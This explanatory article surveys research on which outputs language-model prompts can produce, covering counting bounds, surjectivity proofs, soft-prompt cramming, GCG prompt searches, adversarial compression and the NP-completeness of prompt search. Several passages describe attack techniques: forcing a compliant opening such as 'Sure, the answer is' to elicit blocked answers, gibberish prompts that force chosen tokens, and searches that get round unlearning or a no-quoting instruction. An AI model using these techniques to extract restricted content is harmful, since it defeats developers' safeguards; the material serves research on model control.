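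Finding a prompt that produces a chosen output is easier than recovering the original prompt, because any prompt that works will do. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed a model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 of these continuations. In theory, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other prompt fits as well as the original. The original had an average loss of 0.410, compared with 0.523 for an empty prompt. GCG found strings of gibberish that made the number sequences more likely than the empty prompt did, reaching a loss of 0.470, but none of them named the animal in 20 runs. Their own method, which optimizes a soft prompt and then has the model put it into words, reached 0.437 and named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

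Many prompts can lead to the same output because greedy decoding uses only the most probable token and ignores everything else in the final state. The theorem doesn't rule out even a model that begins every answer with "No". Such a model might give "No" a probability of 0.91 after one prompt and 0.92 after another, so the states would differ but the output would be the same.

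## Which outputs some prompt can produce

The simplest way to make a language model produce a given text is to ask it to repeat the text. If the model repeats it exactly, the text is a reachable output, and no search is needed. This works for any string the model copies reliably, including strings of random words that nobody has written before. The prompt must be longer than the output, since it contains both the instruction and the text. For example, a ten-token instruction and a 500-token text make a 510-token prompt.

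GPT-6 Astra's input limit is about seven times its output limit, so any output it has room to write would also fit in a prompt, along with an instruction to repeat it. It is less certain that the model would copy 128,000 random tokens, the longest output it can write, without an error. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* cites earlier work in which even transformers trained specifically to copy became less reliable as the strings got longer. A model may also refuse to repeat a text, though some other prompt might still produce it.

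Anyone who uses this method to find a prompt for a chosen text has to know the text already. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that the method therefore can't reveal information the user lacks, such as someone else's personal data. Attackers who want new information often look for a prompt that produces only a harmless opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", and let the model continue. Once the model has written that opening, it is more likely to give an answer that the developer tried to block.

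### Prompts shorter than the output

Under greedy decoding each prompt has one output, so there can't be more reachable outputs than prompts. With digits in place of tokens, there are 100 prompts of two digits and 1,000 outputs of three digits, so at least 900 of the outputs have no two-digit prompt. In general, V^m prompts of m tokens can reach at most V^m of the V^n possible outputs of n tokens, which is a share of

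V^m / V^n = V^(m−n)

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 40 billion of the possible twelve-token outputs. Including shorter prompts barely raises this limit, and adding the same text to every prompt doesn't raise it. The limit applies to any model that gives one output per prompt, so better training can't remove it.

Sampling loosens the limit a little. The probabilities of all twelve-token outputs after a given prompt add up to one, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 400 million twelve-token outputs with a probability of at least 1%. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* notes that an output unreachable under greedy decoding can never have a probability above one half.

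The counting limit applies only when the prompt must be shorter than the output. Even then it doesn't identify which outputs are unreachable, and most twelve-token strings are gibberish that nobody would want. Ordinary English carries only 1.5 to 3.25 bits per token by the earlier estimate. A ten-token prompt carries 176 bits, enough to give a different prompt to every ordinary text of about 54 tokens at the higher figure, or about 117 tokens at the lower. Counting therefore doesn't rule out that every sensible paragraph has a prompt much shorter than itself.

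Yu and colleagues prove two limits by comparing the number of short prompts with the number of answers. They count a prompt as successful if its loss is at most α, which means that the answer has a probability of at least e^(−α). In one result, the prompt for an answer of L tokens may have up to c × L^d tokens, with d between zero and one, so it grows more slowly than the answer. Some answer of length L then has no successful prompt whenever

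L > (c + α)^(1/(1−d))

The exact formula multiplies c by log_V(V + 1), which is 1.0000004 for a vocabulary of 200,000. If the prompt may have up to 10√L tokens and the answer must have a probability of at least one half, then α is 0.69 and the formula gives 114. At every length from 115 tokens up, there is therefore at least one answer that no allowed prompt can produce with that probability.

The other result covers prompts whose length is a fixed fraction c of the answer's length L. Once L exceeds α/(1 − c), again leaving out the factor close to one, there is at least one answer that no such prompt can produce. This happens for answers of seven or more tokens when prompts are up to 90% as long as the answer, and for answers of 70 or more tokens when prompts are up to 99% as long. Neither threshold depends on the model's size or training.

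A specially built model can come close to the counting limit. Yu and colleagues take a fixed set of questions, none of which is the beginning of another, and a maximum answer length. They assign a separate prompt to every possible set of answers, and an earlier theorem guarantees that some transformer can memorize the whole list. With a single question, the prompt has to be only a few tokens longer than the answer. Such a model would be a huge lookup table, so the result is little evidence about which prompts work on a model trained on ordinary text.

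### How a short prompt's effect fades

The counting argument does not depend on how a transformer uses its prompt. Yu and colleagues also prove a limit that comes from how attention works. For any transformer and any small number ε, there is an answer length beyond which a short prompt changes the average loss per answer token by at most ε, where "short" again means that the prompt grows more slowly than the answer. By the corresponding theorem for tasks with many queries, a model that does badly on long answers without a prompt does almost as badly with a short one.

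Attention takes weighted averages, so if all positions had equal weight, a prompt's share of the average would shrink as the answer got longer. A ten-token prompt followed by 990 tokens of the answer would contribute 1%.

A short prompt can still produce a long output. The token-forcing loss takes the earlier tokens of the answer as given. After 500 tokens of a bread recipe, the next token depends mostly on the recipe so far, so deleting the instruction "Write a bread recipe" makes little difference. But when the model generates the text itself, that instruction determines the first few tokens, which lead to a recipe instead of a poem. The theorem is a problem for attempts to produce long answers whose tokens are hard to guess even from the tokens before them, such as lists of random digits.

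The theorem gives no figure for the length at which the effect fades, and that length could be far beyond any context window. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a token whose score is 20 higher than another's gets about 485 million times the weight. One prompt token could therefore outweigh a million tokens of the answer. Small changes in the average loss can also add up. Lowering the loss by 0.01 per token over 10,000 tokens lowers the total by 100, which multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 10⁴³.

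The same fading limits what one prompt can do for two questions. Yu and colleagues consider two different questions of equal length whose answers share a very long text and differ only in the last token. By the counting argument, a long enough shared text needs a long prompt. The question then sits between a long prompt and a long answer, and the model's states after the two questions become nearly identical. The model can't give a high probability to one last token after the first question and to another after the second, so the average loss can't fall below about 0.6. No transformer can therefore get arbitrarily low loss on every such pair of answers with one shared prompt. This limit doesn't apply when each question can have its own prompt.

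### Free choice of input vectors

Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether a trained network can produce every possible output, given the right input for each, a property called surjectivity. Their inputs and outputs are lists of vectors instead of tokens, so the searcher has the same freedom as with a soft prompt.

Their main theorem concerns a design that most modern transformers use. Each part of the network normalizes its input vector x, computes something from the rescaled vector, and adds the result to the original x:

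g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here LN is the normalization and f is the computation. The theorem states that g is surjective for every continuous f. To show that some x gives a chosen output y, the proof goes as follows:

1. The rescaled vectors have limited length, so f can never add a vector longer than some number M, however long x is.
2. An input x gives the output y exactly when x = y − f(LN(x)).
3. The right-hand side is always within distance M of y. It therefore sends every point of a sufficiently large ball to a point in the same ball.
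4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point solves the equation in step 2.

For example, suppose the inputs and outputs are single numbers instead of vectors, f never adds or subtracts more than 3, and the chosen output is 10. At x = 7 the output is at most 10, and at x = 13 it is at least 10. Since the output changes without jumps, it must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

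The argument doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so training can't remove surjectivity. A stack of surjective parts is itself surjective, so the result extends to a whole transformer and to sequences of any fixed length. The added x is essential. Jiang and Haghtalab show that attention without it is not surjective for a substantial range of weights.

They tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their targets were 20 sentences of seven to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, and 25 strings of two to 50 random words. They looked for one input vector at a time, starting each at zero, and used 200 steps of gradient descent to bring the model's output at that position close to the chosen one. This worked for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token.

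GPT-2 can't have seen the articles in training, so producing a sentence does not by itself prove that a model memorized it. Jiang and Haghtalab urge caution in using outputs as evidence in copyright disputes. Their warning applies mainly to unusual inputs. It applies less when someone types the first paragraph of an article and the model continues with the second, because nobody has adjusted thousands of numbers to get that result.

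Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorem assumes direct control over the input vectors and doesn't cover token prompts with autoregressive generation, in which the model writes one token at a time and reads it back. In the GPT-2 test, the searcher chose a separate vector for every output position, but with an ordinary prompt the searcher chooses only the tokens before the answer. Real tokens also limit each position to one of V vectors. The theorem is therefore compatible with Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's result that most altered internal states match no prompt.

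Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that step-by-step generation can't produce some pairs of output vectors. The model takes a list of freely chosen vectors and computes an output vector b₁, then takes b₁ as its next input and computes b₂. Each layer adds only a limited amount to the vector it receives, so b₂ can't be further from b₁ than some constant C, whatever the initial vectors are.

This doesn't prove that any two-token text is unreachable. After the software picks a token, the model's next input is that token's own input vector, not the model's output vector. That input vector may be far from b₁. Many different output vectors also lead to the same token, so a model can be unable to output most vectors and still produce every pair of tokens.

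Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations will make a common type of robot controller perform it, even though the controller also reads its own earlier actions. The controller receives a new observation before each action, so an attacker can correct its course at every step, but someone who sends a language model a single prompt cannot correct the output as the model generates it.

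### What limited precision rules out

The surjectivity proof relies on exact real numbers. Computers round them, and *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* uses this to limit what even soft prompts can do. Suppose each vector consists of d numbers between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε. A soft prompt of m vectors then has at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

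distinguishable versions. It can't reach all V^n outputs of n tokens once n exceeds

m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Thus, every output can be reachable only up to a length that grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond that length, the maximum share of outputs that can be reached falls by a factor of V with each extra output token. Some much longer outputs may still be reachable, such as one word repeated thousands of times.

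For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the paper gives d = 768, V = 50,304, r = 63.62 and ε = 1/1,024. These values give a limit of about 835 output tokens per vector. In the paper's soft-prompt experiments, such limits were 8 to 20 times higher than the models' measured performance on ordinary text. The theorem also covers hard prompts but adds nothing for them, because counting token sequences already gives a limit of one output token per prompt token.

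*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* also argues that a transformer with finite precision has only finitely many reachable outputs, even if prompts can be any length. A model with a fixed context window has finitely many hard prompts, so the result is obvious in that case. The theorem matters for an idealized model with no window limit, which could reach infinitely many outputs if it could copy strings of any length.

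The proof needs a stronger assumption than rounding. It treats a prompt as a distribution, which records what vectors occur and in what proportions. Without position information, an attention layer gives the same result for a text as for two copies of it, because the averages don't change. The paper assumes that the model gives the same output for two prompts if their distributions are close enough. It calls this assumption non-trivial and proposes an alternative, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of a prompt's tokens doesn't change a transformer's output. It gives 0.001% as an example of a fraction for which this is trivially true.

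That example is doubtful for long prompts. In a million-token prompt, 0.001% is ten tokens, enough for the sentence "The meeting has moved to Thursday at noon." If a model can find that sentence and answer a question about it, deleting the sentence changes the output. The assumption could still hold for a smaller fraction or for much longer prompts.

Even if the assumption holds, the bound on the number of outputs is too large to matter, because it is doubly exponential in d. For Pythia 160M, the bound has more than 10^3,900 digits, so the theorem guarantees an unreachable output only at lengths above 10^3,900 tokens. Current context windows hold about 10⁶ tokens.

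The paper supports the theorem with a copying experiment. The researchers trained existing models further on random strings of at most 50 characters or tokens, each followed by a separator and a copy of itself. Training stopped when the model copied strings of length 50 perfectly, or after 10,000 steps. As the strings grew beyond that length, accuracy stayed near 100% and then dropped sharply at a point that differed from model to model. The paper takes this as a sign that every transformer has a limit that longer prompts can't overcome.

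The drop may instead reflect the training, because the models were trained on strings of length up to 50 and then had to copy longer ones, and networks often fail on lengths they weren't trained on. The test also tried only one prompt for each string, the string itself followed by the separator. Another prompt might succeed where that one fails, so the string isn't necessarily unreachable. All the failures occurred within the models' context windows, at lengths far below the one at which the theorem guarantees an unreachable output. A better test would search for other prompts for the strings that the models failed to copy. The paper leaves an empirical evaluation of this bound to future work.

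### Tokens that can never be the most probable

An output can also be unreachable because it contains a token that greedy decoding can never pick. A model computes a token's score by multiplying its final state by the token's output vector, number by number, and adding up the products. The state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Llama 3.2 1B scores 128,256 tokens from a state of 2,048 numbers, and Gemma 3 270M scores 262,144 tokens from a state of 640. Researchers call this constraint the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

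Suppose the state were a single number b, and three tokens had the output vectors 1, 2 and 3. Their scores would be b, 2b and 3b. The third token scores highest if b is positive, and the first if b is negative. The second can never score higher than both of the others, although it always has some probability. The same is true for longer vectors whenever a token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, because its score is then the same weighted average of their scores and can't be higher than all of them.

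Jiang and Haghtalab give a condition under which a token can get the highest score. A state that points in the same direction as the token's output vector must give that token a higher score than any other. If all output vectors had the same length and different directions, every token would meet this condition, so the tokens that may fail it are those with short vectors. If a token meets the condition, the surjectivity theorem guarantees that some list of input vectors makes that token the greedy output. Whether a hard prompt can do the same remains an open question.

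Such blocked tokens seem to be rare. In 2022, Andreas Grivas, Nikolay Bogoychev and Adam Lopez checked 150 public language and translation models and found blocked tokens in 13. These tokens were very infrequent and unlikely to affect output quality. That check predates current models, and newer evidence is less direct.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* estimates, for seven small models, how much of the space of final states gives each token the highest score. The researchers drew 50 million random points from a box around the states they had observed and recorded the top-scoring token at each point. A single token scored highest at 81% of the points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and at 38% in Llama 3.2 1B. In most of the models, the tokens that came top most often were spaces, punctuation marks and common words. The distribution was much more even in Gemma 3 270M, where no token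 scored highest at more than about 0.01% of the points.

Most tokens ranked first at between one in a million and one in 100 million points. A token at the bottom of that range would more likely than not fail to appear in 50 million draws, so a missing token may still have a small region. Real prompts also differ from random draws, because a request to repeat a rare word steers the state toward that word's region, however small it is.

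### The results compared

| Result | Main assumptions | Does it cover hard prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Any string that the model copies is reachable | The model follows the instruction without error, and the prompt is longer than the string | Yes |
| Prompts of m tokens reach at most a share V^(m−n) of outputs of n tokens | Greedy decoding; m is smaller than n | Yes |
| Some answers have no successful short prompt (Yu and colleagues) | The prompt is shorter than the answer, which must reach a set probability | Yes |
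| A short prompt hardly changes the average loss on a very long answer (Yu and colleagues) | The prompt grows more slowly than the answer; the required length is unknown | Yes |
| Every list of output vectors is reachable (Jiang and Haghtalab) | Free choice of an input vector at every position; normalization before each computation; exact real numbers | No |
| Some pairs of successive output vectors are unreachable (Jiang and Haghtalab) | The model reads back its output vector instead of a token | No, because ordinary generation reads back tokens |
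| The length up to which all outputs can be reachable grows at most in proportion to prompt length (*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*) | Finite precision and vectors of limited size | Yes, but simple counting gives a stricter limit |
| The number of reachable outputs is finite for prompts of any length (*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*) | The model can't distinguish prompts with similar distributions of vectors | Yes, if the assumption holds |
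| Some tokens can never be the greedy choice | The token's output vector is a weighted average of others | Yes, and soft prompts too |

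## How many input tokens it takes to fix an output

For any model, most random strings cannot be produced by a prompt shorter than the string itself, so fixing one as the output normally takes at least one input token per output token. To find out how many it takes in practice, researchers choose target outputs, search for prompts that produce them and count the successes.

### Choosing the next token

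In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tried to control a single output token. They took a passage x₀ of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it, and tried to make the model continue with a chosen token y. They write Rᵏ(x₀) for the set of outputs reachable this way. They call a model k-ε controllable on a collection of pairs (x₀, y) if, for a random pair from the collection,

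P(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can produce the target in 97% of the pairs, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

The search first tried every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt and kept the best. It then tried every token in front of that one, and repeated this step up to a length of three tokens. If this failed, the search used GCG to try to find prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens. The table gives the share of targets that the search reached in three open models.

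| Target token | Pairs | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token that comes next in the article | 5,000 (500 for Falcon 40B) | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | 1,875 (750 for Falcon 40B) | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A random token from the vocabulary | 616 | 46.4% | – | – |

The high success rates in the first row are not very surprising, because the model often already gives the real next token a high probability. But with random targets, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least probable tokens the most probable. Among the random targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the length of the prompt it needed.

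All these percentages are minimums, because a failed search rules out a working prompt only if it tried every possible prompt, and this search did that only for one-token prompts. At ten tokens, GCG tested about 26,000 of the roughly 10⁴⁸ prompts that Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows. It found no prompt for 330 of the 616 random targets, and nobody knows how many of those have a working ten-token prompt.

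For real next tokens, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially as the prompt got longer. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

They also prove that a prompt of limited length cannot make a single attention layer produce certain outputs. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from the prompt and the fixed text. To produce a chosen output vector, the prompt must cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that points in other directions. If that part is longer than k × γ at any position, no prompt of k vectors can cancel it. The value of γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length allowed for the prompt vectors. Because the limit is proportional to k, a prompt with more vectors can cancel a larger contribution.

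This theorem may rule out very little in practice, because γ includes the exponential of an upper bound on the attention scores and can therefore be enormous. It also leaves out the rest of the transformer, so it can't explain the 330 failures.

### The exchange rate for tokens and vectors

Fort used Pythia 70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, to measure how the number of tokens an attacker needs to control grows with the length of the output. Each trial started with 40 random tokens and a random target of one, two or four tokens. The search went through the context from the beginning, one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the best one.

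Half of Fort's trials succeeded with about 11.7 replaced tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. The weighted average is about eight input tokens per output token. The one-token result is close to that of Bhargava and colleagues, whose ten-token prompts produced 46% of random targets in a model a hundred times as large.

Other models and searches can need far fewer than eight input tokens per output token. Asking a model to repeat a long text, when it works, takes only slightly more than one. Pythia 70M was not trained to follow instructions, and a search that goes through the positions only once can miss good combinations of tokens.

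Fort also let the attacker change the vectors that the model computes from the first few tokens, which gives the same freedom as a soft prompt. After 300 steps of gradient-based adjustment, control of one token's vector was enough to fix about 24 random output tokens in Pythia 70M. Each output token therefore took about 1/24 of a token's vector. The maximum output length t grew in proportion to the number of vectors a, and shrank if the attacker could change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector or had to use the same change in n different contexts:

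t = κ × f × a / n

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one vector can fix. It was about 119 for Pythia 1.4B in the trials that varied a and n. By the formula, one vector in that model can fix about 119 tokens after one context, or about 15 after each of eight contexts.

To compare vectors with tokens, Fort counts bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each gives the attacker d × p bits to choose. Fixing κ tokens from a vocabulary of V means determining κ × log₂ V bits of output. If each bit of output takes χ bits of input, then

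d × p = χ × κ × log₂ V, so χ = d × p / (κ × log₂ V)

For Pythia 70M, d is 512, p is 16 and V is 50,304, which gives 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 21.7 bits of input per bit of output. With tokens, the ratio is 8.3 whether counted in bits or tokens, because input and output tokens carry the same number of bits. A vector controls about 200 times as much output as a token does, but less output per bit. One likely reason is that the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors.

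Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, χ was between 15 and 25. Fort takes this as evidence that a model's vulnerability depends mainly on how much input the attacker controls relative to the output. But Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same vector size and vocabulary, and χ was 49 for one and 27 for the other. Something besides these dimensions, perhaps the training, must also matter.

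Control also depends on how far the altered vector is from the output. Fort tested this in Pythia 70M by putting random tokens between the two. Up to about 100 tokens made no visible difference. Beyond that, κ fell linearly with the logarithm of the distance, to about 8 at 2,000 tokens, which is almost the model's whole context window. Extrapolated, this line would reach zero at roughly 9,000 tokens, but no experiment has shown that it continues that far, so it's a poor guide to control in a million-token window.

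### Cramming a text into a few vectors

In 2025, Yuri Kuratov and colleagues introduced a test called cramming, which measures how much text a soft prompt can make a model produce. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* describes the procedure:

1. Choose a target text and a number of vectors, m.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the vectors to lower the token-forcing loss of the target.
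3. Let the model generate from the vectors alone, using greedy decoding.
4. Count a success only if every token matches the target.

The paper repeats the test on models with up to 3 billion parameters, using one to five vectors and 3,000 adjustment steps. For each number of vectors and each text length, it tries 20 targets. Some are passages from books and others are strings of random tokens.

Success rates stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation with book passages and 99.5% with random tokens. The drop was less regular in the Llama and Gemma models, but the growth in this length was still close to linear.

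Book passages could be longer than random strings before the success rate dropped. Kuratov and colleagues had found a similar gap. A model can predict much of an ordinary sentence from its beginning, so the vectors only have to supply what it would otherwise get wrong.

The paper compares these results with its precision-based limit on output tokens per vector. For book passages, it reports how many times larger the limit is than the measured growth. Dividing the limit by this factor gives the approximate number of book tokens each vector could fix.

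| Model | Limit per vector | Measured tokens per vector | Limit ÷ measured | Refined limit ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 835 | 90 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,100 | 112 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,234 | 288 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1,003 | 71 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,974 | 138 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 513 | 45 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

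Fort reported 36 random tokens per vector for Pythia 160M and 70 for Pythia 410M, compared with 90 and 112 book tokens here. The procedures differ, but the comparison also suggests that ordinary text is easier to produce than random tokens.

The refined limit in the last column uses a separate range for each number in a vector, based on the states the model produced after random prompts, whereas the simple limit uses the same wide range for every number. The refined limit also accounts for common tokens being the top choice in a much larger part of the space than rare ones, which makes sequences of rare tokens harder to reach.

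These corrections bring the limit closer to the measurements, but it is still an estimate, not a proven maximum. It assumes that the regions for successive tokens are independent, and the adjusted vectors are not constrained to the ranges that random prompts produced.

Even the refined limit is 4.6 to 10.8 times as high as the measured growth. For texts whose length falls between the two, the right vectors may exist even though 3,000 steps of adjustment failed to find them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the length a search can reach grows linearly, but weaker evidence that limited precision is the reason.

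### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

A model can sometimes produce a text from a much shorter prompt made of ordinary tokens, especially if the text appeared many times in its training data. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use this to define memorization. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

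They count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1.

Nobody can try all the shorter prompts, so researchers use repeated GCG searches to estimate the ratio of the text's length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it. The first search uses five tokens. After a failure, the next search uses five more tokens, and after a success, it uses one fewer. Suppose the text has 24 tokens. The search might fail with five tokens, succeed with ten, nine and eight, and fail with seven. It then stops, because adding five would take it past a length that already worked. The shortest prompt found has eight tokens, so the estimated ratio is 24 / 8 = 3. The true ratio could be higher, because a better search might find a prompt of six or seven tokens.

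Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat for a famous quote and used a search to add tokens to the request. Two added tokens, one of them a fragment of the quote's first word, produced a quote beginning "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". The researchers count only the two added tokens as the compressed form, so counting the request too would lower the compression ratio.

The main tests used Pythia 1.4B and four kinds of text. Of 100 famous quotes, 47 had a ratio above 1, and the quotes' average ratio was 1.17. Some sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data also had ratios above 1, including "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." No sentences from news articles published after the model's training did, nor did any of 100 random strings.

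The result for random strings was almost certain in advance, because with Pythia's vocabulary at most about one in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. The news articles are a better test, because this limit doesn't rule out short prompts for ordinary sentences. GCG found none for the news sentences, but a better search method might. If it did, a ratio above 1 would no longer separate memorized sentences from new ones.

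A test with paraphrases raises a similar doubt. Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the 100 quotes, which lowered the average ratio to 0.68 and the share above 1 to 11%. They conclude that the ratio measures memorization of exact wording. But most of the reworded quotes were presumably not in the training data, so the 11% may include false positives, though some paraphrases may have stayed very close to the originals.

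Texts that follow a rule are another difficulty, because a short prompt can produce a long one that the model need not have memorized. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 is an example. Schwarzschild and colleagues call such cases a gray area and say their main concern is creative work. They also suggest comparing the ratio with how much an ordinary compression program shortens the same text. Far fewer of their samples count as memorized by that stricter standard.

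The ratio is useful for checking whether training a model to forget something has removed it from the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, it no longer gave the exact original answer to any of those questions. But prompts shorter than the answers could still produce many of them, so the information was still in the weights. The same was true of Harry Potter texts in a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget them.

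Telling a model not to give famous quotes had even less effect. The instruction stopped the original two-token addition from working, but a new search found another short addition that worked. In a test of five quotes, the average ratio was at least 4.7 both with and without the instruction.

A search takes from a few minutes to about ten hours per text, so testing a whole training set this way would take a great deal of computing time.

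### Steering a conversation

Most people who want to control a model care more about what it says or how it says it than about its exact tokens. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) treat a meaning as a set of equivalent sentences and argue mathematically that some prompt can lead a well-trained model to any meaning, though the probability may be small. They add that developers could design the sampling process to steer the model away from unwanted states before it reaches them.

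Their analysis covers only sentences that a person could have written and would understand. Bhargava and colleagues object that this leaves out gibberish, which prompt searches often find.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures control in conversations without assumptions about how the model works. The user sends messages after an initial prompt, and a fixed procedure measures some property of the model's response, such as its length or formality. A value of that property is reachable from an initial prompt if some sequence of messages produces it by a chosen turn. A model is controllable over a set of values if every value in the set is reachable from every initial prompt.

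Cheng and colleagues estimate what is reachable by sampling messages at random and recording the results. For a property like formality, they first divide the scale into N bands. Suppose a band comes up with probability p or more in each random conversation. The chance that m conversations all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one of up to N such bands is at most N × (1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the number of conversations must satisfy

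m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

Their theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten bands and both p and δ at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough for at least a 95% chance of including every band that has a probability of 5% or more.

The guarantee doesn't cover results rarer than p. If one message in a million produced an extremely formal response, 104 random messages would almost certainly miss it, even though some messages do produce it. Lowering p to one in a million would take about 5.3 million conversations.

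To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues sample several starts and keep only the values reachable from all of them. They therefore exclude formal responses if the model rarely gives them from even one start.

In experiments with text and image generators, models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and the results varied widely with the model, task and type of output. The researchers therefore call controllability "surprisingly fragile".

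This is consistent with the high success rates from 2023. Bhargava and colleagues needed only the right next token, used an algorithm to find an unusual prompt for each case, and averaged over many cases. Cheng and colleagues measured a property of the whole response, sampled the user's messages instead of optimizing them, and required success from every start. A four-token string of gibberish could therefore make "teapot" a model's next word even if the same model gave no ten-word answers in 104 ordinary conversations.

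## Why a prompt that exists can be hard to find

Bhargava and colleagues found no ten-token prompt for 330 of their 616 random targets, but some of those targets may still have one. Checking a prompt is much easier than finding one, as with many puzzles. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, but solving one may take all evening, and the gap widens as the grid gets bigger.

### P, NP and NP-complete problems

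Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps for a problem of size n and some fixed k. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. For a problem with 100 yes-or-no choices, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while trying every combination takes about 10³⁰.

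A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of NP, making P and NP the same class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ, but nobody knows whether this helps with P and NP.

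### The complexity of finding a prompt

Yu and colleagues prove that prompt search is NP-complete. Given a transformer and a set of queries and answers, the problem is to decide whether any prompt within a length limit brings the average loss down to a chosen threshold. The limit is a polynomial in the length L of the longest answer, for example 10L² tokens. Without it, a prompt could be too long to check in polynomial time.

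The problem stays NP-complete with only one query and one answer. It also stays NP-complete if the prompt has to produce the answer under greedy decoding instead of reaching a certain loss. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is at least as hard.

A fast method for deciding whether a prompt exists could also be used to find one. The searcher could check each token in the vocabulary to see whether some working prompt starts with it, fix the first token that passes, and move on to the next position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 200,000, this takes at most 200,000 decisions per position, or 2 million in all. Each decision is a problem in NP, so the fast method could handle it once it is translated into a question about whether a prompt exists.

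### From a logic puzzle to a prompt

The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a prompt search. A 3-SAT formula has variables, each of which can be true or false, and clauses, each of which joins three variables or their opposites with "or". The puzzle is to choose truth values that make every clause true. Here is a formula with three variables:

1. A or B or C
2. not A or B or not C
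3. not A or not B or C

If A and C are true and B is false, clauses 1 and 3 are true but clause 2 is false. If only B is true, all three clauses are true.

Yu and colleagues build a transformer from the formula. Its vocabulary has one token for each variable, one for each clause and a stop token. How often a variable's token appears in the prompt determines that variable's truth value. Attention that weights all positions equally computes each token's share of the text so far. With N variables, the model treats a variable as true if its token makes up at least 1/N of the text, and as false if the token is absent or nearly so. A prompt of nine "B" tokens makes B true and the other two variables false.

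In this example, the query is the clause token "1", and the target answer is "2", "3" and the stop token. The model checks one clause at each step. It writes "2" after "1" only if clause 1 is true, writes "3" after "2" only if clause 2 is true, and stops after "3" only if clause 3 is true.

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B" nine times | True | True | True | The model writes the target answer |
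| "A" nine times, "C" nine times | True | False | True | The model goes wrong after "2" |
| "A" nine times, "B" nine times | True | True | False | The model fails to stop after "3" |

A prompt that works gives a solution to the puzzle, and almost every solution gives a prompt that works. The exceptions are solutions in which the variables are all true or all false because, for example, N variables can't each take up 1/N of a text that also contains clause tokens. Yu and colleagues test these two cases separately, which takes almost no time. Their proof also assumes at least six variables and six clauses, so the small formula only illustrates the idea.

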